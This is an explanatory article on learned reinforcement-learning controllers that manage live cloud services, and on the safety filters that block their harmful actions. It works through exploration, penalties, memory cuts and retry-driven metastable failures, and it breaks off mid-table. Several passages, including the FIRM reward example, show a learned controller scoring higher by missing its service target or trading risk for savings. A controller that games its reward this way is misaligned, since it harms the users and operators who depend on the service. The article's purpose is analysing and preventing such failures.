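# How unconstrained learned controllers damage the systems they manage, and which failures safety filters are meant to prevent

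## Learned controllers, live systems and safety filters

A learned controller is a program that sets the resources or configuration of a running computer system using a policy learned from data or by trial and error. It might choose how many copies of a web service to run, how much memory a job gets, or how a network treats its traffic. Engineers have long used hand-written rules for these decisions, and researchers want to replace those rules largely because they leave so much hardware idle. The systems are usually live, meaning that people depend on them while the controller acts, and a bad decision reaches those users as slow pages, failed purchases or lost data. A safety filter is a component between the controller and the system that passes, changes or blocks each action the controller proposes.

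### The control loop

Every controller of this kind runs in a loop, observing the system, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, describes the same loop for human operators, who measure the service, compare the result with a target, work out what has to change and change it.

For example, a concert ticket service might run as 10 replicas, identical copies that share the incoming requests and can each serve 100 requests per second. On an ordinary afternoon, the load is 600 requests per second against a total capacity of 1,000, so each replica is 60% busy. The operator has also set a service-level objective (SLO), a stated target for service quality. In this case the target is to answer 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds, which is one of Google's own examples. At this load, the remaining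 1% allows 21,600 slow requests an hour.

The number of replicas affects whether a service meets its SLO, because with fewer replicas each one handles more requests, queues form, and responses slow down. The slowdown can be sudden, since services often have what Google calls a "performance cliff" beyond some level of load.

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a score. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists its five parts as agent, environment, state, action and reward. For the ticket service, the agent is the controller and the environment is everything it acts on. The state is the condition of the service at a given moment, such as the number of working replicas and the length of the queues. The controller's only information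 about the state is telemetry, meaning measurements that can be late or wrong. An action is a command such as "run 8 replicas". The reward is a number that scores the result. It might subtract one point for each running replica and a hundred for each minute in which the service misses its SLO.

A policy is the mapping from what the controller observes to the action it takes. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The total matters because removing replicas raises the reward immediately, while the penalty comes only with the evening rush. To find out which actions increase the total, the program also has to explore by trying actions whose effects it does not yet know. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a plain reinforcement learner typically explores at random and executes undesired actions many times. On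 a live system, users suffer the effects of those trials.

### Rule-based and learned autoscalers

An autoscaler is a controller that fits capacity to load. The standard rule-based one belongs to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services in containers, and its documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives the whole rule in one line:

$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{current metric}}{\text{target metric}} \right\rceil$$

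The metric is often processor use. Suppose the ticket service has a target of 60%, and processor use follows load. At 600 requests per second the ratio is 1, so the service stays at 10 replicas. At 900 the replicas are 90% busy, the ratio is 1.5, and the rule gives 15 replicas. At 300 it gives 5. By default, the autoscaler repeats this calculation every 15 seconds, ignores deviations of less than about 10%, and, when scaling down, uses the highest count it has computed in the past five minutes. Operators set a minimum and a maximum, and can limit how many replicas it adds or removes per minute. The method is simple, and its great advantage is that anyone with the formula and the measurements can work out beforehand what the controller will do.

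The rule reacts only after load has arrived, and new replicas then take time to start. *SLO-Scaler* (2026), which proposes a forecasting autoscaler, puts the delay in threshold-based scaling at 30 to 90 seconds. If the ticket load jumps from 600 to 1,200 requests per second, the service falls 200 requests further behind each second, and after a minute 12,000 are waiting. Processor use is also an indirect measure of waiting time, which is what users care about.

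Operators protect themselves by running far more capacity than they need, and learned controllers are meant to put that idle capacity to use. *BACC* (Liu, Farkiani and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report on more than 2,100 organisations in which average processor use in Kubernetes clusters was only 10%. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS post on a project to build an operating system around learned policies, puts the figure for the public cloud below 10%.

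VERA, which Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, built to set memory limits for scientific and other heavy computing jobs, is a learned controller with all its parts in plain view. Every two seconds it takes in 14 measurements, among them the memory in use, the recent trend, the peak so far and the rate of failed memory requests. Its action is a number $a$ between −1 and 1, which moves the current limit $L$ by at most 10%:

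$$L_{\text{new}} = \text{clamp}\,(L + 0.10\,a\,L,\;\; 64\ \text{MB},\;\; 2L_0)$$

The clamp keeps the result between 64 MB and twice $L_0$, the operator's original limit. In normal operation, the reward is highest when the job uses about 87% of its limit. The reward turns sharply negative when the limit drops below what the job is using, because Linux then kills the job and, without saved checkpoints, the work is lost. The policy learned when to raise the limit from training on 3,353 recorded traces, without a hand-written rule.

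On a live Google cluster, VERA reclaimed 31.6% of the spare memory, with at most one out-of-memory failure in 100 runs. Kubernetes' own memory autoscaler would have recommended increasing the allocation by an average of 7.9% of the spare memory, and its recommendations would still have been too low in 30 runs. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Kubernetes tool, because it works from up to eight days of history and a job on its first run has none.

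Learning and forecasting have also brought gains in controllers that set replica counts, in service quality as well as cost. *Genetic Programming for Self-Adaptive Auto-Scaling of Microservices* (2026) describes AutoSLO, which averaged 12.36 replicas on a test web shop where the Kubernetes rule averaged 25.05. AutoSLO had a handful of SLO violations, each over within two minutes, which its designers deliberately accepted. BACC forecasts demand, optionally with a learned model, and uses a hand-written procedure to turn the forecast into a replica count. In simulation it met the SLO in all 20 settings, while the Kubernetes rule met it in 16. Where both complied, BACC used between 10.7% and 55.5% fewer replicas. Liu and colleagues also replayed two workloads on a real cluster with the Kubernetes rule at one fixed target. The rule left most of the failure allowance unused on the steady workload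 and exceeded it on the bursty one, where BACC complied in all three runs.

These controllers save resources by removing idle capacity, but that capacity also absorbs mistakes. At a load of 600, the ticket service with 10 replicas can lose three and still keep up. With 7 replicas, it is already 86% busy, and losing one leaves it with no spare capacity.

### What a safety filter does

Write $x$ for the state of the system, $a$ for the action the controller proposes, and $A(x)$ for the safe set, the actions that are safe in that state. The filter $F$ is then

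$$F(x,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A(x),\\ \arg\min_{a' \in A(x)} d(a,a') \;\text{ or }\; b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two actions, so the $\arg\min$ term is the safe action nearest to the proposal. The alternative, $b(x)$, is the action of a fallback controller, a simple, trusted program that takes over when the filter blocks the learned controller. $b(x)$ must also lie in $A(x)$, because otherwise the filter would replace one unsafe action with another.

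For the ticket service, a number of replicas is safe if their combined capacity exceeds the load, though a real limit would leave more margin. At 600 requests per second, at least 7 replicas are needed. If the learned controller requests 5, a filter that picks the nearest safe action orders 7. A filter that uses the Kubernetes rule with its 60% target as the fallback controller orders 10. Both can handle the load, but ordering 7 keeps most of the learned controller's saving, while ordering 10 leaves more spare capacity.

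Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they alter the action:

- **Masking** removes the unsafe options from a discrete list before the controller chooses, so that 5 replicas is never on offer.
- **Projection** moves an unsafe value, typically a continuous one such as a memory limit, to the closest safe value.
- **Replacement** discards the unsafe proposal and, in its most common form, hands the decision to a fallback controller.

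The "closest" safe action is hard to define when the actions differ in kind. Eight replicas is closer to seven than to ten, but there is no natural distance between "restart the server" and "add a replica". *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026), which filters the actions of a learned network controller, uses a task-specific penalty for substituting one action for another. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests using the learner's value estimates to choose among the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues compared the three forms on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. These results are weak evidence for a cloud service, where the actions and delays are quite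 different.

The idea comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning. In control engineering, *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) traces action replacement to work by Sha in 2001. Gillula and Tomlin proposed in 2011 to compute a set of safe states and a control policy that may override a learner to keep the system within that set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built on that work with a filter that searches, before each action, for a backup plan leading to states known to be safe. Shielding, which comes from reinforcement learning, uses a supervisor to override the learned policy when it would cause unsafe behaviour. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, treat the two approaches as closely related and stress that a safety filter is independent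 of the policy it guards. An operator can therefore retrain or replace the controller and keep the filter.

The hard part is constructing $A(x)$. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, build it from a set of safe states. An action is safe if every state it could lead to in the next step, under any disturbance the model allows, is in that set. Each state in the set must also have some action that keeps the system inside it. Otherwise the filter can reach a state where $A(x)$ is empty and there is no safe action to substitute. For example, seven replicas may seem sufficient for a load of 600 at 9:59, but if a popular sale opens at 10:00 and new replicas take two minutes to start, no command given at 10:00 will prevent an SLO violation.

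A sound filter, such as that of Krasowski and colleagues, may reject harmless actions but never approves a harmful one, provided its model covers how the real system behaves. Excess caution reduces performance. However, Oh and Nguyen (2025) prove that a filter that is permissive enough does not lower the performance that learning finally reaches, although hard limits during training have a reputation for holding learners back.

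### Always forbidden, or harmful only in some states

Some commands are wrong whatever the load. An autoscaler should never delete the database of sold tickets, and a request for minus two replicas is meaningless. A filter can block such commands with a fixed list or a fixed range, without measuring anything. The minimum and maximum in the Kubernetes autoscaler are limits of this kind, as is VERA's clamp.

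By contrast, whether it is safe to halve the number of replicas depends on the load. At 600 requests per second, halving leaves the ticket service with a capacity of 500, and 6,000 requests pile up in the first minute. At 300 requests per second, the Kubernetes rule would issue the same command, and the five remaining replicas would be 60% busy. The filter therefore has to check the load, because always blocking halving would lose the savings that justified the learned controller, and always allowing it would eventually cause an outage.

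A fixed range like VERA's can still allow harmful actions. A 7 GB memory limit kills a job that is using 8 GB, yet the range allows that limit because it is far above the 64 MB floor. Only the penalty in the reward discourages the policy from making this cut, and the penalty doesn't rule it out.

A limit that depends on the state is more useful but also more fragile, because it relies on telemetry and a model of the system. Stolz and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes and tyres wear while the filter's assumptions about them stay fixed. Software changes faster than brakes and tyres wear. If a new release of the ticket service cuts what each replica can serve from 100 requests per second to 80, a filter that still assumes 100 will approve 7 replicas for a load of 600 requests per second, although they can serve only 560.

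## How trial and error on a live system causes harm

A learned controller can issue harmful commands even when it works as designed. While exploring, it tries bad actions as well as good ones. Early in training, even the action it rates highest may be poor. After long training, the reward may still favour an action that saves resources at some risk to users.

### Exploration at random

The simplest way to explore, which engineers call epsilon-greedy, is to pick a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action that currently looks best. Suppose the ticket service runs under such a controller. It decides every 30 seconds, explores 10% of the time and has five actions: halve the number of replicas, remove one, change nothing, add one, or double the number. A day contains 2,880 decisions, which gives

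$$2880 \times 0.10 = 288 \ \text{random actions}, \qquad \frac{288}{5} \approx 58 \ \text{halvings a day.}$$

On average, the controller randomly halves the number of replicas once every 25 minutes. It does this regardless of load, so a halving is as likely in the evening rush as at four in the morning. A two-hour rush will contain about five random halvings on average, and the chance of none is below 1%. About once a day, two random halvings will come back to back and leave a quarter of the replicas running.

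Lowering ε reduces these numbers in proportion, but it also slows learning, because the controller gathers less information about the actions it does not favour. Even with ε at 1%, there are about six halvings a day. Other algorithms explore by adding random noise to a numerical action or by drawing actions from a probability distribution. *Safe RL for Core Network autoscaling* (Long and Fraysse, 2024) points out that most exploration methods do not account for the risk of an action.

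In the simulated Kubernetes service in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a random policy changed the replica count by up to two every 15 seconds. Depending on the workload, it cost 1.8 to 2.8 times as much as the standard Kubernetes rule. Under periodic and steadily rising load, it also repeatedly missed the service-level objective, which the rule always met. A controller that explores 10% of the time does less damage because its next decision can reverse a bad random one, but a queue can build up before the replacement replicas are ready.

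Letting a controller explore only actions that a filter considers safe can keep it from finding better ones. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this precaution in five small simulated worlds, using a shield that estimates the risk of each action from the data so far. When the shield also restricted random exploration, the learner stopped trying new actions once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the worlds it missed better routes. The researchers therefore let random steps, 5% of the total, bypass the shield by default. This works in a simulation, but on a live service the shield is most important during those random steps.

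A learner with no shield must take an action before it can learn that the action may lead to an unsafe state, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) explains. The same paper warns that agents that keep exploring after training may continue to act unsafely. Reviewers should therefore ask how much a learned controller will explore in production and whether it ever stops.

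### The early policy

When the controller isn't exploring, the quality of its decisions depends on its policy, and a new policy is based on almost no experience. In *AWARE*, an unusually detailed study, Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences on a five-node Kubernetes cluster in a public cloud. They ran 16 workloads typical of commercial cloud use, including web serving, image processing and file compression, with load patterns from Microsoft's data centres.

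Qiu and colleagues compared a learned autoscaler called FIRM with the rule-based Kubernetes autoscalers on the same workloads. FIRM set each workload's processor and memory limits and its number of replicas. It needed about 400 training episodes of 100 decisions each to outperform the rule-based autoscalers.

| Training episodes | SLO violations, as a multiple of the rule-based level | Processor utilisation against the rules | Memory utilisation against the rules |
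|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 56.1 | −32.3% | −28.8% |
| 101–200 | 22.2 | −42.9% | −30.5% |
| 201–300 | 12.7 | −22.1% | −26.5% |
| 301–400 | 10.1 | −10.0% | −7.8% |

The rule-based autoscalers had five violations per 100 episodes, while FIRM had an estimated 280 in its first 100. Over 400 episodes, FIRM had roughly 500 violations, compared with 20 for the rules if their rate stayed the same. Most of FIRM's violations came from giving workloads too few resources, yet it also used the hardware less efficiently than the rules in every block of episodes. A policy early in training can cause both problems by swinging between too many resources and too few, as Qiu and colleagues describe.

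Four hundred episodes contain 40,000 decisions. The ticket service makes one decision every 30 seconds, so its users would get worse service for about two weeks before the controller performed as well as the rule it replaced. Some workloads don't last that long. According to *RAPID*, a 2023 paper on faster learning in public clouds, cloud workloads may run for less than an hour or two, while the leading deep-learning controllers of the time could need several hours of initial learning.

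Part of the damage may be due to FIRM's algorithm, DDPG, which outputs continuous numbers. Qiu and colleagues also started it with the exploration setting at 1.0. Zhang and colleagues trained six algorithms for 50,000 decisions each, and DDPG did worst. It settled on a single replica in all five of its training runs, which was cheap but missed the SLO on a huge scale whenever the load varied. PPO, a widely used algorithm which chose from a discrete list of actions in this study, had no violations under constant, periodic or steadily rising load. A better algorithm therefore avoids some of the harm. But Zhang and colleagues counted violations only after training, so their results don't show how many PPO would have caused during training.

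Long and Fraysse, of the telecoms company Orange, trained a version of PPO to scale the core of a mobile network on a physical testbed, using up to five virtual machines. This version tries to keep crashes below a limit. During training it caused six crashes in 3,000 decisions over 134 hours, about one every 22 hours. It dropped far fewer sessions than two older learning algorithms, but Long and Fraysse give no figure for a rule-based controller on the same testbed.

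### Why a penalty does not forbid an action

Designers usually discourage harm by subtracting points for it. Suppose an action saves 5 units and has a 1% chance of incurring a 100-unit penalty. Its expected value is

$$5 - 0.01 \times 100 = +4.$$

A controller that maximises its reward will take this action every time, because the saving outweighs the expected penalty. In general, an action that saves $s$ and brings a penalty $P$ with probability $p$ is worth taking whenever $p < s/P$, so here the controller will accept any risk of harm below 5%.

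The penalty must be larger to deter smaller risks, above 500 units for a 1% risk and above 5,000 for a 0.1% risk. But the designer seldom knows the risk $p$ in advance, and it changes with the load. The same trade-off appears in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where the reward subtracts 0.01 per replica at each decision and 1 per SLO violation. Removing a replica therefore increases the expected reward as long as it raises the chance of a violation by less than one percentage point.

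The controller also learns about the penalty only by incurring it. If each of the ticket service's 58 random halvings a day carries a 1% risk of a penalty, there is a 56% chance that the first day passes without one. Until the first penalty, halving appears to save 5 units with no downside, so the controller will begin to choose it deliberately.

Even after a penalty arrives, the controller may go back to the action that caused it. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of each action's value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, it moved 10% of the way. Leaving aside later rewards, one result of −95 (the saving minus the penalty) lowers an estimate of +5 to −5. Seven harmless tries then bring the estimate back above zero. If the controller tried a halving at random every 25 minutes, it would return to choosing halvings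 after about three hours.

In complete training runs by Brorholt and colleagues, frequent rewards outweighed rare penalties. In one simulated world, learners chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a small risk at every step. Despite a strong penalty, learners without a shield ended up on the risky road. Their average reward was 9.57, compared with 5.12 for shielded learners, but 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. Over 100 steps, that is a risk of only about 0.5% per step. The shield blocked the risky road only when it looked 100 steps ahead, because the accumulated risk over 75 steps or fewer was too low to trigger it.

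Another of the worlds rewards learners for passing close to a gravity well. Unshielded learners earned 30.35, the best score of any method, but 99.2% of their episodes were unsafe. Learners with a shield that knew the true probabilities earned 19.86, and 4.5% of their episodes were unsafe.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) found a milder form of the problem on a simulated slippery path beside lava. The learner received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. These falls can be hard to see in the reward curve because a policy that falls in 5% of the time and otherwise reaches the goal still averages 0.9 out of a possible 1. In a second world, where the learner had to avoid a patrolling adversary, the unshielded version learned neither the task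 nor the safety rule, while the shielded version quickly learned to reach the goal.

These are toy worlds, and Pranger and Könighofer averaged only five runs per setting, so their results are weak evidence of how often a cloud service would fail. The argument about crash penalties still applies, and Long and Fraysse's simulated phone network comes closer to a real service. Their standard PPO controller could earn at most 1 point per decision for using memory well and lost 10 for a crash. Over 48,000 decisions on recorded call traffic, it caused more crashes and dropped more calls than any of the four variants that counted crashes separately from the reward and set a limit on them.

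Delay weakens a penalty further. Most learners discount the future, so a reward or penalty counts for slightly less with each decision before it arrives. Qiu and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per decision. With decisions every 30 seconds, harm that appears three hours after the action counts for $0.99^{360}$, or 2.7%, of its full weight. A penalty of 100 then counts as only 2.7 when the learner chooses an action, which is less than an immediate saving of 5, even if the harm is certain.

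Many controllers fold the SLO itself into a weighted sum. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), which describes an autoscaler for small computing sites near users, the SLO has a weight of 0.55 beside terms for processor use, successful requests and stability. FIRM's reward, which Qiu and colleagues kept, has two parts. For processor and memory it is

$$r = 2\alpha \cdot SP + (1-\alpha)\,(U_{\text{cpu}} + U_{\text{mem}}),$$

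where $U$ is the fraction of a resource in use and $SP$ is the target response time divided by the measured one, with a maximum of 1. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and a service that meets its 100-millisecond target with both resources half used. Its reward is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. Now cut resources until both are 80% used and responses take 125 milliseconds. $SP$ falls to 0.8, and the reward becomes $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. The controller scores better by missing the target.

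Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, call treating an SLO as one term in a weighted sum a "category error", because the system must meet an SLO, while a weighted sum lets the controller violate it in exchange for gains on other terms. They also show that a single score can hide what a controller is doing. One published autoscaler gives SLO compliance a weight of 0.90, resource cost 0.09 and reconfigurations 0.01. In their tests, it reconfigured the service about 1,500 times per test window, compared with 56 times for a simple threshold controller, but this difference barely affected the score.

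Constrained reinforcement learning tries to repair this by adjusting the penalty during training. In its most common form, the penalty weight $\lambda$ follows

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda + \eta\,(C - d),\; 0\big),$$

where $C$ is the measured rate of harm, $d$ the permitted rate and $\eta$ a learning rate. The weight grows only while the controller is exceeding the limit, so the method still depends on harm having occurred. *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) tests such a learner on deciding where tasks from connected devices should run, with a target of at most 2.1% of critical tasks late. The learner finished at 2.6%, and only one of ten training runs met the target. In a larger system none did. The limit also applies to an average, so it can allow a very harmful action that is rare enough. Constrained learning can reduce harm considerably, as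 the phone-network simulation shows, but a filter that checks each action does a different job.

### Training away from users

An alternative is to train the controller offline or in a simulator, switch exploration off, and deploy the finished policy. Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, did nearly this for a service that draws heatmaps of movement in a city. Their controller adjusts how much of the city a map covers, how much of the data it uses and how often it refreshes. They trained the policy, froze it, and ran it on a live cluster under realistic and saturated demand. They recorded no processor or memory violations, and maps were rarely late.

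This is good evidence for freezing a policy, but the policy is only partly responsible for the result. ARGOS also confines every setting to a range the client has accepted, guards against exhausting resources, and checks capacity before admitting a request.

A simulator is only as good as its model of the real system. Khilji and colleagues note that public simulators leave out competition between services for shared hardware, very short bursts of traffic and irregular scheduling delays, all of which matter greatly in production. *KIS-S* (2025) describes an autoscaler for AI models that was trained entirely in simulation and consistently beat threshold-based rules. The autoscaler did less well under sudden spikes and random load, and its designers planned to move it to live measurements and online learning. For mobile networks, *SafeSlice* (2025) argues that controllers will still need to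 learn online after deployment, even if their offline training included the safety constraints.

A learned controller can be trained on records of the real system instead of in a simulator. In *Improvement of Systems Management Policies Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning*, Tesauro and colleagues (2006) let a controller based on queueing theory run the system while the learner trained offline on the data. The learned policy outperformed the queueing-based one, and to their surprise, training required no exploratory actions.

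AWARE, the system that Qiu and colleagues built in response to their measurements, applies the same idea to Kubernetes. Rule-based autoscalers run the service at first, while AWARE records every state, action and reward. The learner trains on this record without controlling the service. Once the average reward reaches a threshold, set at about 130 per episode to match the rule-based autoscalers, the learner takes over and continues to train live. When its reward is high and steady enough, AWARE stops updating the policy and keeps using it.

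Qiu and colleagues tested this in 100 trials on a larger cluster, using applications built from the original 16 workloads. Before training converged, the guided learner had 16.9 times fewer SLO violations than the same learner starting from scratch, with 47.5% higher processor utilisation and 39.2% higher memory utilisation. Such a large improvement from a simple measure makes it hard to justify starting an unguided learner on a live service.

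The method has two weak points. The first is that the record contains only what the rules did. If they never halved a service's resources under heavy load, the learner has no data on the effect of doing so. AWARE steers the learner towards actions that resemble those in the record, which is safer but limits what it can discover before going live. The second is that the handover is sensitive to where the threshold is set. When Qiu and colleagues set it higher, the rules stayed in control indefinitely because the measured reward never reached it. This suggests that the test reflects the reward the rules earn, which doesn't show that the new policy can match them, so an operator should test the policy separately before the handover.

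### When the workload changes

A good policy may perform poorly after a new release or a change in customers' habits. Qiu and colleagues trained FIRM on one application until it stopped improving and then moved it to the others. Its reward fell by 45.6% on average. Even though it kept what it had already learned, it needed about 230 episodes of retraining, which would take eight days at the ticket service's pace.

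Smaller changes also lowered the reward. Larger files reduced it by 12.8% and required about 70 episodes of further learning, while a shift from low to high traffic reduced it by 21.8% and required 107 episodes. A service that changes every few weeks would therefore go through the harmful early stage of learning repeatedly.

The operator can keep the policy frozen and accept that it will fit less and less well. How much performance suffers depends on the controller and the change. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on one randomly varying load, then tested the frozen policy on other patterns. Under bursty traffic, it had 54% fewer violations than the Kubernetes rule at 24% higher cost, but it did no better than the rule under a sudden threefold spike. In Khilji and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, freezing an autoscaler that normally learns as it runs raised its cost score from 204.1 to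 608.9. When Qiu and colleagues changed file sizes and traffic levels after training a policy, the version without retraining had 3.1 times as many violations as AWARE, which retrains.

AWARE instead monitors the reward and resumes live training when it falls too low or varies too much. This exposes the service to trial and error again when the policy is already performing badly. To shorten retraining, AWARE uses a second network that summarises how a workload behaves, so the controller can use what it learned from similar ones. AWARE adapted 5.5 times faster than ordinary retraining. At that rate, 230 episodes would fall to about 42, which would take a day and a half on the ticket service. The speedup depends on the new workload resembling those in the training set, which included 800 generated applications, and an unfamiliar workload still needs further training.

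For high-stakes applications, Qiu and colleagues offer a more cautious option: the rule-based autoscalers take over again while the policy retrains offline. This spares users the experiments, but the service runs only as efficiently as the rules allow until the new policy is ready. The more often the workload changes, the less time the learned controller spends improving efficiency.

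## Cutting resources too deeply or too quickly

When a service loses capacity, it usually keeps running at first, but requests wait longer and longer. The outcome depends on how long the shortage lasts and what users do while they wait. A single halving of the ticket service's capacity, which random exploration would order 58 times a day, illustrates this sequence.

### How the queue grows

At a load of 600 requests per second, halving the 10 replicas leaves capacity for 500. With load $L$, capacity $C$ and an empty queue at the start, the queue $Q$ after $t$ seconds and the wait for a new request are

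$$Q = (L - C)\,t, \qquad \text{wait} = \frac{Q}{C}.$$

The queue grows by 100 requests per second. Half a second after the cut it holds 50, and a new request waits 100 milliseconds, which is the entire SLO target. Every later request is slow, so the service uses up its hourly allowance of 21,600 slow requests in about 36 seconds. After five minutes, 30,000 requests are waiting and a new one waits 60 seconds.

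Restoring all 10 replicas gives the service 400 requests per second more capacity than it needs, so it clears the queue in 75 seconds. By then, about 225,000 requests have been slow, ten times the hourly allowance. If the replicas take two minutes to start, the queue reaches 42,000 requests before it begins to shrink. The controller can't safely experiment with cuts, because it can remove capacity immediately but needs time to restore it.

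The harm from a cut depends on whether capacity stays above the load with some margin. Going from 10 replicas to 7 leaves capacity for 700 and creates no lasting queue, but the smaller cut from 7 to 5 causes the outage above. A service therefore needs a floor, the least amount of a resource it must keep.

### When retries keep the overload going

The example so far assumes that clients wait as long as it takes to get a response. In practice, client programs often give up after a timeout and send the request again, while the service may still spend time on the abandoned original. Suppose each client retries once after 10 seconds. From 50 seconds after the halving, new requests wait more than 10 seconds, so their retries start to arrive at 60 seconds. With each request sent twice, the load is 1,200.

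The queue now grows by 700 requests per second and holds 174,000 after five minutes. Restoring all 10 replicas no longer ends the outage, because they can process 1,000 requests per second while 1,200 arrive. The queue keeps growing, waits stay above 10 seconds, and the retries continue. If all 10 replicas had been restored after one minute, they could have processed the 6,000 waiting requests in six seconds at full speed, and the retries would have stopped.

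Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary disturbance overloads a system and the overload sustains itself after the disturbance has gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on failures at Facebook. To find out how common these failures are, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 cases at 11 organisations in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, but typical cases may be shorter because companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents.

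Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the disturbance ends:

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L \times w_C}$$

Here $C_{\text{norm}}$ is normal capacity, $w_L$ is the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which overload can divide the capacity. For the ticket service with one retry per request and no loss of capacity, the result is 1,000 / 2 = 500, which is below the normal load of 600. To be safe against any temporary disturbance, the service would need more than 12 replicas.

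Few operators would pay for that much idle capacity, and a service above the safe load can still recover from a disturbance. According to Huang and colleagues, it will recover if the amplification reached during the disturbance stays below the ratio of normal capacity to normal load. With 10 replicas that ratio is 1.67, so the ticket service is sure to recover as long as clients re-send fewer than two in three requests. With 7 replicas the ratio is 1.17, and recovery is guaranteed only if clients re-send fewer than one in six. A learned controller that runs the service on 7 replicas saves 30% of the hardware but gives up most of this protection, even though the service still meets its SLO on an ordinary day.

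In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server as busy as the ticket service with 7 replicas. The server could handle 35 requests per time step and received 30, and clients re-sent unanswered requests every four steps. One surge in load caused only a brief disruption, but another left a backlog that kept growing after the load returned to normal.

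A long queue can also keep a server from recovering after a surge. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server with a capacity of 10 requests per second and a normal load of 5. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests per second, a server that allowed 150 requests to queue did not recover in the remaining half hour, but one with a limit of 35 did. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to serve, so the server works on requests whose senders have already given up, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds and the answers arrive in time.

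Several remedies therefore lie outside the controller. Clients can wait longer before each new retry, or the server can keep retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer the separate queue because it avoids the extra delay. Once a failure is under way, operators usually have to reduce the load by turning users away, as they did in more than half of the cases Huang and colleagues studied.

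Bronson and colleagues regard the feedback loop as the root cause, rather than the event that triggers it, because many different events can lead to the same failure. Brooker (2021) calls this view uncontroversial. A safety filter that only blocks sudden cuts therefore can't prevent all such failures. If the controller has gradually reduced the ticket service to 7 replicas, a surge in sales or a failed machine can start the same loop without any further action from the controller. The filter has to keep capacity above a minimum as well as limit how quickly the controller cuts it.

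Recovery can also take much longer than repairing the original fault. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the virtual-machine service EC2 remained down for about 12 hours after engineers restored the database where the October 2025 Amazon Web Services outage began. A penalty that counts SLO violations only during the minute after a cut would miss nearly all of such a long failure.

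### Why memory cuts are more dangerous than processor cuts

Cutting a process's processor time slows it down but doesn't kill it. Linux enforces a processor limit by pausing the process, so one limited to half a core can typically run for 50 milliseconds in every 100. A request that needs 60 milliseconds of processor time then runs for 50, pauses for 50 and runs for another 10, so it finishes after 110 milliseconds and misses the ticket service's target. Because the process survives, some controllers lend a service's idle cores to other jobs and take them back when the load rises.

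By contrast, if a process is short of memory and Linux cannot free enough, for instance by dropping cached copies of files, Linux kills the process. This can happen to the jobs that VERA manages.

Suppose each ticket-service replica has a memory limit of 4 GB and uses 3 GB. If capacity is proportional to processor time, the service can still handle 700 requests per second after a 30% cut in processor time, which is more than the load. A 30% cut in memory lowers the limit to 2.8 GB, below the 3 GB each replica uses. Linux can then kill all 10 replicas at once, leaving the service unable to handle any requests. If the restarted replicas grow to 3 GB again, Linux kills them again, and the outage continues until someone raises the limit.

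A cut in processor time can also cause a memory failure, because waiting requests take up memory. If each of the 30,000 requests in the earlier example occupies 50 KB, the queue adds 300 MB to each of the five remaining replicas. A replica with only 200 MB to spare would crash, and the other four would take on its load.

Even when nothing is killed, memory pressure can reduce the remaining capacity. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which engineers put a core service under peak load on a busy day. As queues grew, the service spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees memory that a program no longer needs. This slowed its jobs and lengthened the queues further. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below the SLO until they restarted the service. A filter that checks processor and memory limits separately can miss this interaction.

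### How small cuts add up

Limiting the controller to small cuts works if it can observe the effect of each cut before making the next. But if its telemetry is late, it may make several cuts based on the same outdated measurement.

Suppose a controller sets the processor limits of the ticket service every 30 seconds, using telemetry that is two minutes old. It cuts capacity by 20% whenever the telemetry shows the processors less than 70% busy, and raises it by 25% whenever the telemetry shows an overload. The load stays at 600.

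| Time | Action | Capacity after the action | Actual condition | Telemetry |
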